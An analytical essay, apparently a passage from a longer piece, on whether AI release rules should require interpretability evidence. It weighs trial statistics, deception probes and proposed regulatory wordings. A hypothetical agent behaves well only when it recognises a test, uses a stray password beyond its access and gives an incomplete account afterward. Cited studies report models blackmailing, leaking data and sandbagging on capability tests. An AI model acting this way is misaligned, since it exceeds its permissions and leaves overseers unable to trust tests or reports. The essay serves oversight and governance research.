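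If the company notices the intrusion, it can ask the model for its reasons. The logs show that the model opened the old file, took the password and restarted the backup. The model might explain that it needed access to finish the job. That is true, but it omits that the model would have asked first in a simulation. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous paper that opposes making interpretability the test for deployment, cites research in which models often failed to mention in their written reasoning that they had used a hint. Reasons given after an intrusion also come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

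The list of known limitations would contain whatever the developer had found, perhaps that the model makes mistakes with unusual backup software. The most useful entry would be that the developer ran all of its tests in simulations and never checked whether the model could tell they were simulations.

The performance test results would probably look excellent. The model stops and asks in almost every simulated office, so the developer might run tens of thousands of tasks without seeing it misuse a password.

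Researchers who suspected that the model recognizes tests could find its representation of being in a simulation, suppress it and rerun the tests. If the model then started using stray passwords, they would have found the fault before any customer did, without tracing a circuit. A circuit would also show how this representation leads the model to stop and ask. That could help the developer find out whether the same route controls other kinds of restraint, such as not deleting files. But the researchers have to suspect test recognition first. If they searched only for features linked to deception, they might find nothing, because the model has learned different habits for different surroundings and isn't hiding an aim.

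### Evidence that models recognise tests

The scenario is invented, but researchers have observed parts of it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues studied whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 on this task. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human baseline was an AUC of 0.92.

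This shows that a model can recognise many tests when asked to, but not whether models do so unprompted and act on it. The best evidence on that is Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.7 deceived more when researchers suppressed its representation of being tested.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues of models whose goals conflicted with their instructions or circumstances. Models from several frontier developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data, and they distinguished test settings from deployment. Work from 2024 showed that prompts or training can make a model underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while it does well on other tests. Because the researchers induced this behaviour, their results prove only that models can underperform selectively. Together,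 these findings make it plausible that a released model would behave worse in use than it did in tests, but they do not establish how often this happens.

### How many clean trials testing alone would need

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of tasks. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

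(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. To claim that it fails less than once in a million tasks, the developer needs about three million such trials. If the model fails once during testing, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to make the same claim.

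Running three million trials is feasible for a large developer, but someone has to judge them. At five minutes each, the judging would take 250,000 hours, a year's work for about 125 people. A program can do it faster but makes its own mistakes. *Auditing the Audit* describes checks on five safety benchmarks with two models, and none of the ten combinations produced a confirmed result. The faults it identifies include software that extracted the wrong answer from a model's text and alterations to questions that changed nothing. If a judging program misses a failure, that trial is counted as clean.

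The trials also have to be independent. A developer might write 3,000 scenarios and generate 1,000 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the three million trials count as only 3,000, and the developer can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, not below one in a million.

The hardest requirement is that the trials come from real conditions. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, note that what users type next depends on their own choices, the model's replies and the product's design. Researchers can always write down a probability distribution over conversations, but future conversations may not follow it. Without a good reason to think they will, Mukundan and colleagues see no basis for treating an average benchmark score as a guarantee. They accept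 that a guarantee may be possible in a narrow workflow. Unlike a general-purpose model, a tool that only summarises discharge notes in one hospital has fairly predictable inputs.

If a model can recognise tests, its measured failure rate can be misleading as well as uncertain. Suppose the model in the scenario recognises 99 of every 100 simulated offices and always behaves well in those. In the remaining one it fails at its real rate of one in 1,000, so its failure rate in tests is one in 100,000. A developer that runs 30,000 trials has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. It would then report with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, although the real rate is ten times that limit. A customer that gives the model 10,000 tasks a month would expect at most one misused password and get about ten. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal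 the problem.

After release, it is easy to observe a model under real conditions. A service that handles 100 million requests a day receives three million in about 45 minutes. This is a good reason to release a model in stages and monitor it closely, as long as the monitoring detects failures and the first failures are tolerable.

### Proposals for using evidence about a model's internals

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model, somewhat like a medical scan. But he did not want governments to mandate such scans yet, because the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to say what a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release.

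Seth and Sankarapu also avoid a mandate. They propose that organisations that already test models before release, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, try out evidence about internals in a voluntary pilot. The developer would make a claim that someone can test, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Alongside its ordinary test results, it would then supply:

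- a linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity, that predicts whether a request is of the dangerous kind
- a patching experiment showing which components the refusals depend on
- a comparison showing that the probe's signal or the circuit appeared during safety training and not before

An independent verifier would repeat each piece of work inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed. The pass marks would be fixed beforehand, and the developer could negotiate higher marks but not lower ones. The verifier would publish the outcome even if it could not repeat the work.

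The pilot is unusually concrete, so its gaps are easy to see. Disabling the components must reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a drop to 95% would be enough, even though the components would explain very little of the refusing. The example claim is also about behavior, whereas Seth and Sankarapu worry most about hidden aims, and the pilot accepts a claim only if a verifier can decide it on a set of test cases.

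*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets a higher standard, with eight requirements for audits of a model's internals. Experts in the field where people will use the model define what "safe" means, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. The auditors then translate the result into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects. Current methods fail to meet two of the requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully with a measured coverage.

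Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, gives an example of why translation matters. A diagnostic system attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. A doctor who reads this explanation can object that the assumption doesn't hold for this patient, but she could do nothing with a list of active units. Barez presents the approach as a research agenda, not a finished system.

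Mukundan and colleagues start from the claim that an institution wants to make. They wrote their proposal, the Validity Case, for systems that judge people. An employer might predict accurately who will stay in a job for a year, describe low scorers as lacking diligence, and reject them. Each step needs its own evidence, and accurate prediction supports only the first. The institution answers seven questions, including what could undermine the inference, why the evidence applies in this setting, and what changes would require a new assessment. An assessor can then reach one of four findings:

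- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, so the institution must find more, narrow the use or hold off.
- The evidence supports a limited use, and only that use may go ahead.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, so the institution must suspend its reliance and reconsider past decisions.

This structure would transfer well to releases. In the scenario, the developer has evidence that the model asks permission in simulated offices, little evidence that it does so in real ones, and none to support letting it work unsupervised. The second finding would fit, and the developer could release the model with a rule that a person approves every login. Mukundan and colleagues do not require an account of the model's internals.

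*The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes licensing each use of a model separately, based on six components: a defined domain, independent checks on outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a way to contest decisions, and a plan for withdrawal. If any one were missing, the use would not go ahead. Existing regimes also fall short of this standard. The paper cites a review of 692 AI-enabled medical devices approved by the FDA, only 62 of which had documents that included a prospective study for monitoring after sale.

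OpenAI has asked for a different kind of rule. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Such rules depend on what a model can do, so they could work without an explanation of how it does it. A developer could respond to them with a safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case could include a circuit found inside the model, as well as physical security measures such as locked doors.

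### The case for a mechanistic condition

Seth and Sankarapu base their argument on the point that a model that hides something during its tests leaves the same record as a model with nothing to hide. Mukundan and colleagues, writing about hiring and medicine, describe the general problem. If two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't decide between them. To choose one, someone has to justify an assumption that rules out the other or measure something new, such as a model's internal activity.

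Seth and Sankarapu claim less than their title suggests. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias and for showing that a model has a capability. They want evidence from inside the model only for claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or deception. Barez and colleagues say mechanistic understanding might be unnecessary if developers could guarantee safety in some other way, though researchers disagree about whether that will happen. For now, they expect mechanistic understanding to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that tests miss.

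There is some evidence that inspecting a model's internals can detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. However, deception may be rare in ordinary use. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Such a probe is useful for choosing which answers to investigate, but an alarm alone does not establish that an answer is deceptive.

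Opponents can reply that a developer who limits what a model can do doesn't need to know its aims. In the scenario, the fault would do no harm if the customer kept stored passwords out of the model's reach. Limits are often the better remedy, but they can fail. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls on network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests of its cyber abilities, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

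Interpretability can't prove that a danger is absent either, so a condition that demands proof would fail. But if inspection were required, a dangerous model would have to pass the tests and also leave no trace that researchers could find, which is harder than passing the tests alone. *The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether inspection should be a general condition.

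### The case against, with replies

A condition that required developers to explain the whole model would probably amount to a ban, since nobody can do that for a frontier model. Supporters can avoid this by asking about one hazard. Even then, outsiders would struggle to check the answer. Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could already repeat probes and small patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights inside secure environments, but could not do full patching on models with over 405 billion. This is mainly an obstacle to independent checking, since the developer can run the experiments on its own machines. A regulator that can demand the weights, as the European Commission can, could get around this obstacle.

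A condition might also reward explanations for being convincing, whether or not they are true. Mahale's analysts usually drew contradictory statements from one small model. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it risks replacing one kind of fragile evidence with another. They add that a developer could train a model to have a tidy internal signal that passes the probe but plays no part in its real behaviour. They would therefore require several independent lines of evidence and, if the pilot fails, narrow what governments ask developers to prove. That is sensible, but agreement between methods is weaker evidence if one developer picked all of them. A stronger safeguard would be to have the verifier plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the developer's method finds it.

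Even accurate findings about a model's internals can be a poor guide to its behaviour. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. The model could represent a danger without its output mentioning it. Similarly, a probe might show that a safety-trained model represents a request as dangerous even though the model helps with it. This supports the view in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that mechanistic findings can suggest new tests but do not certify a model as safe. A release condition would therefore need behavioural tests as well.

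The remaining objection is that a mechanistic condition would be stricter than the law on medicines, which FDA can approve without knowing how they work. *The Open-Box Fallacy* extends the point to people. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how they think, relying on exams, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the ways medical devices and aircraft fail are better understood, and that physics and chemistry limit how they behave. Surgeons are a harder case for them, because people, like models, may behave well only while they are being watched. But a surgeon who does this harms patients one at a time, while a developer may run the same model for millions of customers at once. The comparison with medicine is a good argument against a general mechanistic condition but not against a narrow one, because drug regulators also ask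 for more evidence when they can't trust a trial.

### Three workable wordings

The lightest option is disclosure:

> For each catastrophic risk it assessed, the developer must publish, before release, the relevant model behaviours that the developer cannot explain. It must also state whether it checked if the model recognises its safety tests and, if so, what it found.

The precedent is the rule that a drug's label must state when its mechanism is unknown, and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could supply a penalty. The condition is close to what Amodei wanted in 2025. A developer could satisfy the first sentence with a paragraph about neural networks in general, so the second is about something specific. In the scenario, the developer would have to admit that it never checked, and a cautious customer could then keep its passwords from the model. But the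 FDA approves a label only after trials have shown that the drug works. Without a similar requirement, disclosure would inform customers but would not block any release.

The middle option accepts interpretability as one form of evidence:

> The developer must show that the risk is acceptable for each stated use. It may rely on tests, evidence about the model's internals, limits on use, or a combination. For each of these, it must name the claim the evidence supports and let an independent assessor repeat the work. Tests that the model can recognise as tests do not by themselves show that it lacks a dangerous tendency.

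Bank supervisors similarly allow interpretability measures in SR 26-2 as one substitute for evaluating a model's theory. Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as one possible means of compliance. The EU's Code of Practice already asks for a justification that could include any of this evidence. The weakness of the bank guidance was that a bank could pick the easiest item on the list. The last sentence of the draft closes that gap by limiting what tests can prove, as Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to do. In the scenario, the developer could comply by requiring a person to approve every login. Insurers and large customers could put the same wording in contracts without waiting for a statute. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) names insurance and procurement among the private arrangements that need verifiable evidence about how models work.

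The strictest option is a required finding on a named hazard:

> A developer may not release a model above the cyberattack threshold for unsupervised use unless an independent assessor finds that the model's good results in safety tests do not depend on it recognising that it is being tested. The assessor must intervene on the model's internals as well as run the tests.

The hazard has to be one that researchers can identify precisely. A ban on models with harmful intentions would be much harder to apply. Responding to Roger Grosse's sketch of a safety case based on interpretability, Goldowsky-Dill asks in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* how anyone would find the features for such an intention. A reply in the same exchange suggests that a rule might have to combine features, so that an active "harmful plan" feature counts only if the model isn't attributing the plan to a fictional character.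 Without that second check, a model would fail for writing a crime novel.

Test recognition is easier to examine, because Anthropic has already suppressed it in a production model. The assessor would need a comparison, since disturbing any part of a network can make it behave worse. Suppose the model misuses a password in 2 of 10,000 simulated tasks, in 3 when she suppresses an unrelated internal signal of the same size, and in 60 when she suppresses the model's representation of being tested. The difference between 3 and 60 is good evidence that the model's restraint depends on recognising the test. If all three figures were about the same, she could find that it does not, though the model might represent tests in a second way that she missed. A developer whose model failed could retrain it or release it only for supervised use.

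Drug law is the best precedent, specifically the Animal Rule and FDA's doubts about trials in which patients can tell which treatment they are on. The draft applies the same concerns to models, and requires evidence about their internals only to establish whether the test was fair. Aviation's traceability rule shows that a regulator can insist on looking inside a product, but it is a weaker precedent because its method works only for code that people wrote.
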